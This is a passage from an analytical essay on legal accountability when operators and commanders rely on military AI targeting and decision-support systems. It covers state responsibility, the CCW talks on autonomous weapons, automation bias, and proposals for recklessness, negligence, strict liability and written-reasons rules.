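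This fits cases like Minab, where the relevant knowledge may have been spread among an analyst, a general and the officer who approved the strike. It also avoids the question of what one person was thinking. But it doesn't make a state responsible for every death by mistake. Bo and colleagues say that lawyers still disagree about when an unintended harmful incident is a breach. A state that took every feasible precaution may have done nothing unlawful. The design of the system matters here, because a state that gives its operators 20 seconds per target for no urgent reason can hardly argue that a longer check was not feasible.

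The main weakness of state responsibility is enforcement. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, settling a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, but it did not accept legal responsibility. The families received money that American courts had refused them and that criminal law could not have provided. But the payment came from public funds eight years after the shootdown, and probably made no difference to anyone who had designed the displays or trained the crew.

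### What states have promised to do

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for training against automation bias, rigorous testing, senior oversight of high-stakes uses, and design procedures that defence personnel can audit. It is not legally binding. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is more detailed on interfaces, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also calls for training in the system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions. Because it is an internal policy, it gives victims' families no right to sue.

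Government experts have been working in Geneva since 2017 on rules for lethal autonomous weapons, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Their *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contains a separate measure to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other measures cover realistic testing, and guidance and training for both operators and the chain of command. Under another provision, states, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible at all times. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the text's provisions on bias, traceable and explainable systems, and accountability, so those provisions were still under discussion.

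These measures may never become obligations. Stop Killer Robots, which wants them to be legally binding, asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures in its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026). The conference that received the experts' work in November did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

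The scope of the talks is an even bigger limitation. Dorsey quotes the talks' working definition from November 2024, which covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening. Systems like Lavender and Maven only propose targets, so they fall outside it. An officer who approves dozens of these proposals a day is at least as likely to show automation bias as someone who supervises an autonomous weapon, but the draft measure against the bias would not apply to that officer's work.

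None of the three documents sets a maximum error rate or describes a test that operators must pass. An armed force could meet a training requirement by showing operators a slide about automation bias once a year. A more useful commitment would be to insert false labels into exercises, measure how many operators follow them, and withdraw the system or retrain the crew if too many do. The existing commitments still matter for blame, because a state that has endorsed them cannot plausibly claim it did not foresee automation bias.

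### A presumption of recklessness

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, suggests that courts should presume recklessness when a commander authorises a high-risk AI decision-support system or fails to prevent its use. The commander could rebut the presumption by showing due diligence. Cho argues that opaque software makes recklessness hard to prove, so the burden should fall on those in charge.

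The blame would then fall on people who have time to think and access to the records. This could well reduce errors, since commanders would want evidence of testing, realistic training and up-to-date data before an attack. But if courts accepted certificates as sufficient evidence, commanders would just collect them. Courts should ask how often the operators had followed false labels in exercises, and what the commander did about it.

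The strongest objection to Cho's presumption is that Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The ICC could hardly adopt the presumption without an amendment. Even then, on a strict reading of Article 30, recklessness would not be enough for most war crimes. A more modest rule would allow, but not require, judges to infer recklessness from a commander's failure to test the system. That would keep much of the incentive to test and leave the burden of proof with the prosecution.

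### Software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy think courts could close the gap by adapting existing law to treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to prevent crimes would require the commander to monitor the system, stop it when necessary and not simply accept its recommendations. Any punishment would fall on people. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because each controls part of how the system works.

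This proposal would extend liability to the people who set thresholds and choose data, and who can prevent many errors at once. Its main problem is that software cannot intend or know anything, so it cannot commit the crime that Article 28 requires, even if we call it a subordinate. The ban on analogy in Article 22 is a further obstacle. The proposal suits developers particularly poorly. Article 28 holds superiors who are not military commanders liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A programmer who left the project three years before the strike would rarely meet that standard, or have any control over the forces involved.

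Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga did not carry out the killings, but the court held that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to them. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system are in a similar position, and that treating them as accessories would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how the system works.

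The comparison with Katanga fails for honest mistakes. Katanga knew that the group he helped meant to attack civilians. Under Article 25(3)(d), an accessory must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. When an operator wrongly believes the system's label, there may be no group with that intent. The comparison would work better if a developer kept helping commanders while knowing that they had decided to attack civilians and were using the software to find them.

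### Recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Coco reports that the legal scholar Jens Ohlin proposes a new offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". It would cover an operator who doubts a label but fires anyway, and a commander who deploys a system knowing it is unacceptably error-prone. Operators who never suspect a mistake would usually be innocent.

Such an offence could discourage commanders from using systems with a poor record. The strongest objection is that it could also discourage them from finding out what the record is. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army checked a sample of Lavender's targets and found that about 10% were wrong. A commander who ordered that check would be more exposed to a charge of recklessness than one who never checked. Legislators could remove this incentive by making it an offence to deploy a system without testing it.

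Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence, or even strict liability, which requires no mental element. Either could carry lower sentences than intentional crimes, to reflect the lesser blame. Even an operator who sincerely trusted the machine could be guilty of these offences.

Coco hopes that liability would make operators more careful, but admits that the evidence is disputed. In Mosier's experiment, accountability had no significant effect on pilots. Liability seems more likely to influence commanders and procurement officers, who have time to consult a lawyer, than an operator with a minute to decide. A negligence offence should therefore cover the people who set the pace, write the training and approve the design, as well as the operator.

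The strongest objection to negligence liability is that prosecutors would probably start with the operator anyway, as they did with Vasquez. A statute could limit this by making an operator liable only if the armed force had specified the check, taught it and left enough time to do it. If those conditions were not met, investigators would have to look further up the chain of command.

Strict liability is much harder to defend. It would punish an operator who completed every check and could not have known that the label was false. It could also lead to deaths, because an operator who faces prison for every wrong approval but no penalty for letting a missile through has good reason to hold fire. Coco accepts that strict liability may conflict with the principle that people should be punished only for their own fault.

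Scharf and Bazzy add that strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, and that reopening the rules could weaken the Geneva Conventions. They also reject Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake's attempt to base strict liability on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which members of a joint criminal enterprise answer for foreseeable crimes by other members. They reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, and that the ICC has never applied it. The treaty objection is weaker against Coco's version, because individual states could pass such a law for their own forces, but the unfairness would remain.

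### Written reasons

The simplest proposal is to make operators explain each decision in writing. Coco takes the idea from a report on automated decisions in criminal justice by the campaign group Fair Trials. Written explanations would not make anyone newly liable, but they would provide evidence about everyone involved. If 50 operators write that they had no time to open the camera, the problem probably lies with the person who set the schedule.

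Writing reasons might also reduce errors, though nobody seems to have tested it on weapon operators. The word "Verify" on the screen did not help Skitka's students, but they could ignore it, whereas a blank box requires a response. It would be better to ask what evidence the operator had apart from the system's label than to ask "Why did you approve this target?", which invites the answer "The system identified it as hostile." An operator who couldn't name any other evidence would realize that there had been no independent check.

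Writing a record takes little time when there is no immediate threat. At one minute for each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked, it would have taken about 617 hours, or 31 hours each for a team of 20. A Patriot crew with a missile apparently coming at them can't stop to write, but a voice recorder could capture what they say to each other.

The most serious objection to requiring explanations is that they soon become routine, and operators learn which wording will be accepted. Supervisors could compare a random sample of explanations with the console logs, and treat a false claim to have opened the camera as misconduct even if the target was correct. Operators who must explain only their approvals may also reject too many correct recommendations to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a brief reason for rejections as well would prevent this.

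Access to the records is just as important. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could make it easier to trace a violation to the people responsible. But logs that only the armed force can see will not help operators whose superiors prefer to blame them, or a family trying to learn why a missile hit their house. The rule would also need to give independent investigators access.
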